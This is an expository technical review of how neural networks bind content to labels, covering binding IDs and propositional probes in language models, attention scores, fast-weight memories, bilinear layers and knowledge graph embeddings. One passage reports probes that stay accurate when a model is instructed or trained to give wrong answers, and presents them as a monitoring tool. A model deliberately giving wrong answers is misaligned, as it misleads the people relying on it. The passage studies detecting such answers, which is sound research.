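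The main experiment changed only the labels. Feng and Steinhardt estimated b₁ − b₀ by averaging over 500 samples, so that the contents cancelled out. They then swapped the two people's labels by adding this difference to the first person's vector and subtracting it from the second person's. The table gives the share of answers that still agreed with the text.

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
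|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Exchange both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

Either exchange alone made the model pair Alice with Thailand and Bob with France, and making both restored the original pairs. The same average difference worked for many names and countries, so content and label must combine at least approximately by addition.

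The labels also transfer between tasks. In texts about three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels and put in substitutes. The model answered 88% of the questions correctly when the substitutes used label differences from the same task, 80% when the differences came from texts about people and foods, and 71% when they came from texts about coloured shapes. Chance is 33%.

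They also found an exception in multiple-choice prompts that listed options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before the question. The vectors at the end of each option contained the letter itself instead of a label shared with the letter.

### Adding labels, multiplying to compare them

The vector e + bₖ has no interaction term between content and label, but it is unambiguous because it holds only one person and one label. If a model added Alice's vector to Bob's, swapping their labels would not change the sum, so the binding would be lost.

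Suppose a model compares two tokens by scoring how well a person's vector x matches a country's vector y as s(x) + t(y), where s and t can be any functions. If one person is paired with France and another with Thailand, exchanging the countries leaves the total of the two scores unchanged, just as swapping fillers leaves an additive encoding unchanged. The model therefore cannot score both correct pairs above both wrong ones without an interaction term between x and y.

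A bilinear score, xᵀHy for some matrix H, can test whether two tokens have the same label. In the simplest case, the label is a number p on one axis of x and a number q on one axis of y, each either 1 or −1. H can be chosen so that the score is pq, which is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. The squared distance between the labels also works, but it contains the same product, since (p − q)² = p² + q² − 2pq. Feng and Steinhardt suspect that attention makes the comparison, since it scores pairs of tokens with a bilinear function.

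### Reading out propositions

A researcher who knew H could use it to read who lives where from the activations. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a way to estimate H from the behaviour of Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions.

They started with a text about two people and moved all the labels to their midpoints, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they added a vector x to the first person's activations and subtracted it from the second person's, and did the same with a vector y for the countries. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of a correct answer. With no perturbation, F is 0.5. It should rise only if x and y match each other as labels, so that near zero

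F(x, y) ≈ ½ + xᵀHy

up to a scale factor. Differentiating once with respect to x and once with respect to y gives H. Any part of F that depends on x alone or y alone disappears, so the second derivative isolates the interaction term.

Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to carry the labels. Swapping two people's activations within these dimensions swapped their countries. This worked even in texts with three people, although Feng and colleagues had computed H from texts with two. A subspace they had trained directly to swap the first two people failed to swap the second and third.

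A propositional probe combines this similarity with ordinary linear probes, which find the names, countries, foods and occupations in a text. It then assigns each country, food and occupation to the name with the most similar label, which yields propositions such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). Feng and colleagues fitted the probes to template sentences and tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. Each text contained six propositions about two people. For comparison, they prompted the model directly.

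"All six" is the share of texts for which the method returned exactly the right propositions. "Overlap" is the number of correct propositions divided by the number of distinct propositions that appear in the true set, the predicted set or both.

| Text | All six, asking | All six, probes | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
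| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, after the same instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after the same instruction | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

A method that found every concept but got only half of the pairings right would have an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33. Replacing the estimated subspace with a random one gave about the same overlap, so the probes' scores depend on binding. Most of the probes' failures come from failing to find a concept. If the four linear probes made independent errors, they would find every concept in only about 68% of the stories and 35% of the Spanish ones.

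The probes stayed accurate when the model was instructed to give the opposite answer or trained to give wrong ones, which makes them attractive for monitoring. But these tests are mild, because the instruction and the training targeted the model's answers rather than its reading of the text. In a test of gender stereotypes, where a text might state that the CEO is female, the probes were less biased than the answers but still biased, so the stereotype seems to affect the binding as well as the answer.

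The method already becomes unreliable with three people. The similarity did not clearly separate the second person's tokens from the third's, even though swapping labels between them worked. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of the 50 dimensions may be unrelated to binding.

### Labels as order of mention

The labels seem to encode mostly the order in which entities are introduced. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama-2-7B texts that put seven objects in seven boxes. One text began "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and ended with "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in that last phrase and looked for the directions along which these varied most. In the middle layers, the boxes lay along one such direction in the order the text had introduced them.

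Moving Box Z's activation one step along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and moving it two steps gave "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of the fourth object, so the steps don't line up perfectly with the boxes. Putting filler words of different lengths before the text barely changed a box's place along the direction, so that place depends on the order of the boxes rather than their token positions.

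Dai and colleagues then removed the relation, using texts like "the coffee and Box Z are scattered around". The objects and boxes were still almost as strongly correlated in order. The direction therefore encodes when the text mentioned something, not whether it is related to anything else. This is enough to identify pairs when a text lists them in a regular order, but not in general.

Some evidence suggests that labels can also follow meaning. Feng and colleagues looked at texts in which "the latter likes cheese, whereas the former likes spinach" came after sentences about Greg and Laura. The tokens about cheese had labels similar to Laura's, although cheese was the first food mentioned. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also reports a subspace for bindings that kept its overall structure when the researchers shuffled the text.

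### Pointers and addresses

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model uses such numbers to answer a question about a story. In the stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. According to the paper, the model copies a serial number to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside information the model may use later. The other, the pointer, goes to the token where the model uses that information. Attention transforms both copies and takes their inner product. If the product is large, attention brings the information to the pointer's token.

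Llama-3-70B finds the drink in two lookups. It uses the numbers of the character and the container to find the number of the drink, then uses that number to find the word. A patching experiment separates these steps. In the first story, the drinks are beer and coffee, in that order, and the answer is "coffee". In the second story, the answer is "tea", which is the first drink mentioned there. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the last token from the second run into the first. When they did this anywhere between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is not the answer to either question. The vector evidently encoded "the first drink", and the model used it to find the word in the first story. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", because by then the vector contained the word.

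This arrangement suits a model that processes text from left to right, before it reaches the question. The vector at a name can't contain a value that comes later in the text. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can contain an address, which a later token associates with the value. The name's vector may therefore still play a part in the binding even if a probe fails to find the value there.

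The stories always had two characters, so "first" and "second" were easy to tell apart. Prakash and colleagues analysed only cases that the model answered correctly.

### Long lists

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that serial numbers become unreliable in longer lists. It tested nine models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and distinguished three ways to find an answer. A positional mechanism looks up a pair by its serial number, a lexical mechanism looks up the pair that contains the name in the question, and a reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

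To tell these possibilities apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on this list with a question about Tim and patched in the last token's vector from a run on "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" If the vector means "second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it means "the pair with Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it points to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

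With 20 pairs or triples in the list, the positional mechanism determined the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as if the mechanism specified the group's position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise and made up for this. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came before the queried word, as in "Who loves tea?", where Tim's vector can't contain the later word "tea".

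Gur-Arieh and colleagues approximated the model's answer probabilities with a formula that adds a contribution from each mechanism and spreads the positional one over neighbouring groups. The formula scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means its probabilities match the model's exactly. A formula with only an exact positional mechanism scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from assigning every group the same probability.

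They also inserted filler sentences between the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

Training also affects which mechanism dominates. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared models trained only on text with models also trained on images. On questions about text, the text-only models relied on position, while the others mainly matched content.

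Facts that change during the text pose another difficulty. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used stories in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes from the last token's vector. The model seems to gather the contents of one box when it is asked about that box, instead of keeping an up-to-date inventory. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines how a model revises its bindings after two boxes swap contents, but only for a single swap.

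### Objects in images

CLIP scores a picture against a caption with a bilinear function, the inner product of their vectors, yet it often pairs attributes with the wrong objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) concludes that CLIP ignores binding when it compares pictures with captions, but not within pictures or captions alone. A bilinear score can therefore capture binding only if the two vectors encode it in compatible ways, just as the labels bₖ and b′ₖ have to match under H.

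The image encoder itself still has one vector per patch, a small square of the picture. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) trained probes to tell from two patches' vectors whether the patches belong to the same object. For DINOv2-Large, an encoder trained without labels, accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". CLIP's image encoder and encoders trained to classify images also beat this baseline, but by less. A masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in missing patches, did poorly.

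According to *I Walk the Line* (2026), the most accurate probe in that work was a quadratic one, which computes

σ(xWyᵀ + b)

where x and y are the two patches' vectors, written as rows, W is a symmetric matrix, b is a constant and σ turns the score into a probability. The argument about Alice and Bob explains why a quadratic probe should have an advantage. A probe that is linear in the two vectors side by side computes s(x) + t(y), so it can learn that patches of sky often belong together, but not that these two patches match.

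However, the advantage does not show that the encoder binds patches to objects by multiplication. Testing whether two patches have the same colour would also take a quadratic probe, even if every patch stored its colour as a plain direction. Sameness is a relation between two vectors, so testing for it requires a product regardless of how each vector stores its content.

The "same object" signal also differs from a binding ID. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) held object size fixed and found that the signal falls roughly exponentially with the distance between patches, down to a floor above zero. Linear, bilinear and more flexible nonlinear probes all showed this. If every patch of an object carried the same label, distance should make little difference. The encoder may instead link patches mainly to their neighbours, which would explain why the signal is weaker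 for large objects.

Models that process both images and text seem to use identifiers. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) found that they use an object's location in the image as its identifier. Some attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) work out the object's location, and others use that location to retrieve the object's features.

### What happens to the product

A network can therefore represent structure without multiplying vectors inside any single activation. Alice's vector, for example, can be a plain sum of content and label. But the network as a whole still relies on products to store the tokens and look them up.

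If the tokens' vectors are the columns of a matrix, the matrix equals Σ xₜcₜᵀ, where xₜ is the vector of token t and cₜ is a one-hot vector for its column. This sum is a semi-local tensor product representation whose roles are the tokens. The transformer does not have to learn this binding, because its architecture keeps the columns separate.

The lookup multiplies too. Suppose we look for the country with a certain label by adding up all the countries' content vectors aₜ, each weighted by how well its label b′ₜ matches a query vector u. The result is

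Σ aₜ(b′ₜ·u) = (Σ aₜb′ₜᵀ)u

The right-hand side is unbinding, applied to a tensor product representation with countries as fillers and labels as roles. The model gets the same result from separate sums without ever building the table. (Real attention also passes the scores through a nonlinear function, which suppresses weak matches.)

Storing elements in separate vectors removes the need for an interaction term only if no vector has to hold two elements whose roles could be swapped. In Prakash and colleagues' stories, the drink's vector contains the serial numbers of both a character and a container. It has to distinguish "first character, second container" from "second character, first container", and a sum can't do this if each number is represented the same way for characters and containers. Giving each kind of number its own subspace solves the problem, but the result is a slot code, which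 has an interaction term between number and slot. The same applies to the vectors at full stops, because a decoder can recover several nouns from them in the right order.

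## Where networks multiply: attention, gated layers and built-in binding

A network that has to work out roles from its input, instead of using fixed ones, must multiply its own activations or do something close to it. In a transformer, attention multiplies vectors from different tokens, and the feed-forward layers of many current models multiply numbers computed from the same token.

### The attention score as an interaction

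Each attention head has a matrix W_Q, which turns the vector x of the token receiving information into a query, and a matrix W_K, which turns the vector y of another token into a key. The score for this pair of tokens is the inner product of query and key, up to a constant factor:

(W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y

An attention head compares two token vectors x and y using the bilinear score xᵀHy, where H = W_QᵀW_K. If x = Σ aᵢvᵢ and y = Σ bⱼvⱼ are sums of concept vectors, the score is Σ aᵢbⱼ(vᵢᵀHvⱼ), with one term for every pair of active concepts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the number of terms can grow quadratically with the number of active concepts. If each token has 50, the score has 2,500 terms.

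*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) makes the score easier to interpret by splitting the query and the key each into an average and a remainder, which gives four terms. The term with both averages shows whether the head looks at the whole text or only at the last few tokens. The term with the average query and the specific key shows which tokens attract attention whatever the query is. The term with both remainders shows which pairs of tokens match. These terms correspond to μ, α, β and γ in the earlier analysis of filler–role pairs, and again only the interaction term shows whether two tokens belong together.

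*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find which properties an attention head compares. The method takes a query q and two keys, one that matches the query in the property of interest and one that doesn't, and averages the outer product qkᵀ separately over many matching and non-matching pairs. Other properties contribute equally to both averages, so subtracting one average from the other cancels them. A singular value decomposition of the difference then gives the directions that carry the property in queries and in keys.

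They tried this on Llama 3.1-8B with texts that put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and then asked for one object's box. In the heads that found the right box, the order of mention took up two or three dimensions and the object's identity nine or ten. Swapping two boxes' keys within either subspace moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping within both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. So the positional and lexical mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues inferred from the model's answers also show up as separate parts of one bilinear comparison. But the method only finds properties that the researcher already knows to look for, and it left part of the score unexplained.

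### A memory made of outer products

An ordinary transformer keeps its keys and values (the vectors that attention passes on) in two lists that grow with the text. It converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exaggerates the differences between them. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show what happens without the softmax. The output for a query q is then

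Σ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (Σ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ)q

where kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j. This is the same unbinding as in the lookup of a country by its label, with values as fillers and keys as roles. A "linear transformer" can actually store the table in brackets instead of the two lists, so its memory stays the same size however long the text is. (In practice, it first applies a function φ to the keys and queries and rescales the result.) Schmidhuber had proposed networks with such memories in the early 1990s under the name of fast weights, because the table acts as a weight matrix that changes with every input.

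The network learns to produce all of these vectors, whereas in Smolensky's original scheme a person chooses the roles. But Smolensky's limit of one role per dimension still applies. Schlag and colleagues trained models to store a list of key–value pairs and return the value for a given key. With 64-dimensional keys, a linear transformer began to make errors at around 60 pairs. Versions in which φ expanded the keys to 128, 256 and 384 dimensions began to fail near those numbers of pairs. Softmax attention did better than all of them but had some trouble beyond 500 pairs.

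Adding outer products also makes it hard to change a binding. Suppose the table holds a = (1, 2) under a key of length 1, and the network adds b = (3, −1) under the same key. Reading the key now returns a + b = (4, 1). Schlag and colleagues therefore have the network read the old value v̄ first and store only the difference:

T ← T + β(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

Here T is the table, v is the new value, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token. In the example, setting β = 1 replaces a with b exactly. This update is called the delta rule.

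The researchers compared the two rules on Wikipedia articles. The table shows perplexity on test articles, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The Performer is a linear transformer with a different φ.

| Model | Update | 40 million parameters | 90 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| Linear transformer | Sum | 38.3 | 33.0 |
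| Linear transformer | Delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 |
| Performer | Sum | 39.6 | 33.8 |
| Performer | Delta rule | 37.2 | 31.8 |

These conditions favour the delta rule, because the tables were much too small. In the smaller models, each head had room for 16 orthogonal keys but had to process 256 words. When the larger models carried their tables through whole articles, the sum rule failed, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta rule reached 29.4. Transformer-XL, which keeps a list of past activations, reached 65.5 with the same amount of memory and 25.5 with about 48 times as much. An explicit table of products thus seems most useful when memory is scarce, while ordinary attention does better when there is room to store the tokens separately.

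### Multiplication within a token

After attention, a feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. In many current models, this layer is a gated linear unit, which computes

P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

where W, V and P are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study the version without σ, called a bilinear layer. It costs little in performance. In their language models, it matched the usual gated layer when both trained for the same time, and was slightly worse when both trained on the same amount of data.

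If w and v are corresponding rows of W and V, one entry of the product is

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries of x. Any direction in the layer's output is a weighted sum of such entries, so it also has the form xᵀQx, where Q depends only on the weights. We can make Q symmetric without changing the output and split it into orthogonal eigenvectors eᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ:

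xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

If only a few eigenvalues are large, the output depends mainly on a few directions in the input. Unlike with probes and sparse autoencoders, we can find these directions without running the network on any data.

The simplest case is the product of two entries, x₁x₂. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

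If only one entry is active, the two squares cancel. Pearce and colleagues found nearly this pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. One output feature promotes words like "good" and "safe" after a negation. It responds when a feature for words like "not" occurs together with a feature that promotes negative words, but barely responds to either alone. Its two outlying eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. The researchers chose this example by hand, but low rank seems to be common. In three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to predict most output features with a correlation above 0.75, counting only inputs on which the feature was active.

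They also trained networks with a single bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. The main eigenvectors for each digit looked like pieces of its strokes and were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved nearly all the accuracy. The researchers could use the eigenvectors alone to construct patterns that, when added to the images, made the network misread digits.

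In deeper networks, this method still relies on sparse autoencoders, which need data, to choose output directions. Eigenvectors are also always orthogonal, but the network's concepts may not be. The exact decomposition doesn't apply to the gated layers of most existing models, because they contain σ.

A product of features isn't yet a binding of fillers to roles, but a bilinear layer can compute one. If a token's vector contains a filler f and a role r in separate subspaces, each hidden unit can multiply one entry of f by one entry of r, and together the units form f ⊗ r. This has to happen before the network adds several pairs together. If the vector already contains the sums f₁ + f₂ and r₁ + r₂, their product is

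f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₁ ⊗ r₂ + f₂ ⊗ r₁

which includes the wrong pairs as well as the right ones. A transformer could avoid the problem by multiplying each word by its role at the word's own token and then using attention to add up the results. This would produce encodings like those that McCoy and colleagues found at full stops. But attention heads that apply different matrices to words in different roles would produce them too, and a good fit to the final vector can't tell us which of these happened.

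A network can multiply two inputs without an explicit multiplication operation. The product x₁x₂ equals ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²], and an ordinary layer can approximate each square with a few straight segments. Whether a network has gates is therefore only weak evidence of whether it binds by multiplying.

### Looking for products in activations

Bilinear layers can also be used to study other networks. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) train an autoencoder whose features are products (l·x)(r·x), where x is an activation and l and r are learned directions. The autoencoder reconstructs x ⊗ x, the table of all products of two entries of x, rather than x itself. For an activation with 1,024 entries, this table has more than a million entries, but training can compute the reconstruction error from inner products without constructing the table.

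Quadratic features are attractive because they can describe curved shapes. A sparse autoencoder's feature responds on one side of a flat boundary, whereas a sum of two squared projections can pick out an elliptical region. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, applied the method to a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Features that combined several squared projections gave lower reconstruction errors than features with only one, and most of the combined features needed about five dimensions or fewer. One combined feature responds positively to "for" in "for example" and negatively to "for" in other contexts.

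Autoencoders trained with similar sparsity settings agreed more than 90% on the subspace they captured, but only 15% to 50% on the individual features. This makes it hard to treat any one list of quadratic features as the model's own. Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing these features changes the model's behaviour.

These results also don't show that Qwen multiplies concepts. If x is a plain sum Σ aᵢvᵢ, then

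x ⊗ x = Σ aᵢaⱼ vᵢ ⊗ vⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j. The table contains products because the researchers multiplied x by itself. Its cross terms record which concepts occur together, and they would be there even if the network's own code were purely additive.

### Running symbolic programs in a transformer

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) shows what a transformer could do with these operations if someone set its weights by hand, for tasks in which a prompt gives one example of a pattern. For instance, a prompt pairs "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)", then gives "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The correct continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The researchers also use patterns of random symbols, so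 that the meanings of the words can't help.

They write a program as a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. A condition can only check whether certain variables have certain values, and an action can only write values into variables. A compiler translates the rules into instructions for an abstract machine that uses queries, keys and values, and then into the weights of a transformer. This transformer has only attention layers, and its attention makes discrete choices instead of spreading weight over many tokens. The researchers prove that their programming language is Turing universal, meaning it can express any computation.

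This construction is a good answer to the old claim that networks of this general kind can't manipulate abstract symbols, but it doesn't show that training would ever find such weights or that existing language models work this way. Smolensky and colleagues say they are asking how a network *could* do the task, and they offer the construction as a source of hypotheses about trained models. The modification to attention also matters, because ordinary softmax attention gives every token at least a little weight.

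### Networks designed to bind

A third option is to build binding into the architecture and let training find the vectors. *Attentive Tensor Product Learning* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) does this with a recurrent network that captions images. The network maintains a filler–role table for the words still to come. At each step, it computes an unbinding vector, multiplies the table by it, and outputs the resulting word.

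The gains were small. The network scored 0.335 on BLEU-4, a standard measure of overlap with human captions, against 0.330 for the best baseline, and 1.013 against 1.012 on another measure, CIDEr. A simpler baseline scored much lower, at 0.292 and 0.889, but the best baseline is the fairer comparison because, like the new network, it used descriptive tags for the images. In labelling words by part of speech, unbinding vectors learned without labels raised accuracy from 97.3% to 97.4% on one test set. Huang and colleagues report a larger gain of 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points in parsing sentences, but only when the network received the correct division into phrases.

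Later designs moved closer to fast weights. Schlag and colleagues count the system in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (2018) among those that learn all the vectors they bind and have an explicit way to replace outdated associations. *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (2024) uses attention to decompose the input into parts before binding. In their work on Othello, Lee and colleagues mention that architectures inspired by tensor products have also improved transformers on mathematics problems, as in the 2019 TP-Transformer, and on summarization.

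Such gains show that built-in binding can help on highly structured tasks. They don't show that ordinary networks lack binding, since an extra multiplication may simply make binding easier to learn. They are also hard to attribute to binding alone, because a new architecture usually differs from its baseline in several ways. The comparison between the sum rule and the delta rule is cleaner, as the models had almost the same number of parameters. But both rules store outer products, so the comparison measures the benefit of being able to revise bindings, not the benefit of having them.

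### Systematic encodings and unsystematic behaviour

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks already combine fillers and roles systematically. Yet Smolensky and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even the best networks lacked the robust compositional generalisation of people, and that their failures were often dramatic. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is still puzzling how a network could have compositional encodings without reliably handling new combinations.

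The tests with withheld pairs show only how a network encodes pairs from its training data. For an unfamiliar pair, the layers that compute the encoding might not produce the product. This possibility is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' view that networks only approximate symbol systems, since the approximation could be worse on unfamiliar inputs.

Even a perfect encoding helps only if the later layers can read it. Suppose a linear readout has learned to return the filler f from f ⊗ r₃ for every word it has met in the third role, and "wug" was never one of them. If the vector for "wug" is a weighted sum Σ cᵢfᵢ of those words' vectors, then

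wug ⊗ r₃ = Σ cᵢ(fᵢ ⊗ r₃)

and the readout correctly returns Σ cᵢfᵢ, the vector for "wug". But if the vector for "wug" points partly in a new direction, nothing in training determines what the readout does with that part. Shared filler vectors with fewer dimensions than there are words therefore make generalisation possible. They don't guarantee it, because real readouts are nonlinear and can learn responses that are correct only for the pairs in the training data.

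Many tests of generalisation also go beyond new pairs of fillers and roles. A network that learns a separate vector for each position, trained on lists of up to six items, can bind those six perfectly but cannot be expected to have a useful vector for the seventh position. Multiplying fillers by roles does not supply one. Smolensky's encoding of trees avoids this problem by building every role from the same two vectors.

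## Relations as translations or as bilinear maps in knowledge graph embeddings

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (France, has capital, Paris). Most knowledge graphs are missing many facts. In 2015, for example, 58% of the scientists in the knowledge graph DBpedia had no link to their field, as Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) note in *Link Prediction or Perdition*.

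Link prediction is the task of filling in facts missing from a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph embedding model learns a vector for each entity and parameters for each relation, and uses a formula to turn them into a score for any triple. The designer chooses this formula, whereas researchers have to work out how a language model combines its vectors after it has been trained. We can therefore compare a formula that adds the relation to the head entity with formulas that multiply the two.

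To test a model, researchers hold some triples out of training and remove the head or the tail from each to make a question. The model scores every entity as a replacement, and the researchers record the rank of the right one, ignoring any other known right answers. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, and Hits@10 is the share of questions for which the right answer is in the top ten. If the right answers to three questions rank 1st, 4th and 20th, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.43 and Hits@10 is 67%.

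The two most common test sets are FB15k-237, which has 14,541 entities and 237 relations from the general knowledge graph Freebase, and WN18RR, which has 40,943 word senses and 11 relations from the dictionary database WordNet. They replaced FB15k and WN18, which were too easy because many of their relations were inverses of one another. In FB15k, a model could infer almost 81% of the test triples from another triple that directly linked the same two entities.

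### How the relation enters the score

In these formulas, h, r and t are the vectors for the head, the relation and the tail:

| Model | Score | What the relation does to the head |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖h + r − t‖ | Adds a vector |
| RESCAL | hᵀMᵣt | Multiplies by any matrix |
| DistMult | Σ hᵢrᵢtᵢ | Rescales each entry |
| ComplEx | Re(Σ hᵢrᵢt̄ᵢ) | Rotates and rescales pairs of entries |
| RotatE | −‖h ∘ r − t‖, with every \|rᵢ\| = 1 | Rotates pairs of entries |
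| TuckER | Σ Wᵢⱼₖhᵢrⱼtₖ | Multiplies by a mixture of shared matrices |

Bordes, Usunier and colleagues proposed TransE, the additive model, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013), partly because word vectors seemed to represent relations like "capital of" as a constant shift. The other models all use multiplication, although RotatE, like TransE, uses a distance as its score.

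### What a translation cannot express

Suppose a triple is true exactly when h + r = t. If the relation is symmetric, as marriage is, then t + r = h as well. Adding the two equations gives 2r = 0, so r = 0 and both spouses have the same vector.

If a relation is a translation, so that h + r = t, all the tails of a given head must have the same vector. When Alice speaks both French and German, French = Alice + r = German, so anyone who speaks French must also speak German. *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* (2018) credits Kazemi and Poole with the general form of this restriction. *On The Expressive Power of Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (2024) points out that a translation also can't represent a relation like "admires" when some people admire themselves and others don't. If one person admires themselves, then h + r = h, so r = 0 and everyone must admire themselves.

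Translations cannot represent the order of relations in a chain. If m is the vector for "has mother" and f the vector for "has father", Alice's mother's father is Alice + m + f and her father's mother is Alice + f + m. These sums are equal, so her maternal grandfather and paternal grandmother get the same vector.

A real model has more room, because a true tail only has to be closer to h + r than the false ones are. French and German can have similar vectors instead of identical ones. But even then there are limits, which we can see by expanding the squared score:

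−‖h + r − t‖² = 2h·t + 2r·t − 2h·r − ‖h‖² − ‖r‖² − ‖t‖²

Every term contains at most two of the three vectors. The model's preference for a tail t over another tail t′ is therefore

2h·(t − t′) + 2r·(t − t′) − ‖t‖² + ‖t′‖²

which is the sum of a part that depends on the head, a part that depends on the relation, and a constant. No part depends on both together.

Suppose Alice was born in Paris and works in Rome, while Bob was born in Rome and works in Paris. Let D be the preference for Paris over Rome. D should be positive for Alice's birthplace and Bob's workplace, and negative for the other two questions. But because D is a sum of a head part and a relation part,

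D(Alice, born) + D(Bob, works) = D(Alice, works) + D(Bob, born)

The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so the model gets at least one of the four answers wrong, however many dimensions it has. This is the same binding problem, with people and relations in place of words and roles.

The proof covers ordinary Euclidean distance, because squaring a distance doesn't change the ranking. It doesn't cover the sum of absolute differences, which Bordes and colleagues also used. With that distance, vectors with three entries are enough to get all four answers right. For example, "Alice" and "born in" can both be (0, 1, 0), "Bob" and "works in" both (1, 0, 0), Paris (2, 2, 0) and Rome (1, 1, 1). This works because the absolute value is nonlinear and supplies the missing interaction.

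Bordes and colleagues expanded TransE's squared score into a series of "2-way interactions". They acknowledged that the model can fail where three-way dependencies are crucial, as in Kinships, a small dataset of family relations. For general knowledge, pairwise terms may capture much of what matters, because different relations usually have different kinds of tails. The term r·t can select the right kind of entity, such as cities or occupations, and h·t can select one related to the head.

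### Relations as matrices

RESCAL, which dates from 2011, gives each relation a matrix Mᵣ. Its score is

hᵀMᵣt = Σ (Mᵣ)ᵢⱼ hᵢtⱼ

or the inner product of Mᵣ with the outer product h ⊗ t. This is also the form of the attention score, with a separate matrix for each relation. The preference for t over t′ is now hᵀMᵣ(t − t′), which depends on the head and the relation jointly. The example about Alice and Bob needs only one dimension: let Alice, "born in" and Paris be 1, and let Bob, "works in" and Rome be −1. The product of the three numbers is 1 for each of the four facts and −1 for each of the wrong answers.

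Matrices can also represent the order in which relations are chained. *Analogical Inference for Multi-Relational Embeddings* (2017) treats a relation as a linear map that should take the head's vector close to the tail's. Following one relation and then another means multiplying their matrices, and the product generally depends on the order, so "mother's father" and "father's mother" can differ.

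RESCAL's drawback is that it has d² parameters per relation, where d is the dimension of the entity vectors. At 200 dimensions, the 1,345 relations of FB15k require 53.8 million parameters in RESCAL but only 269,000 in TransE.

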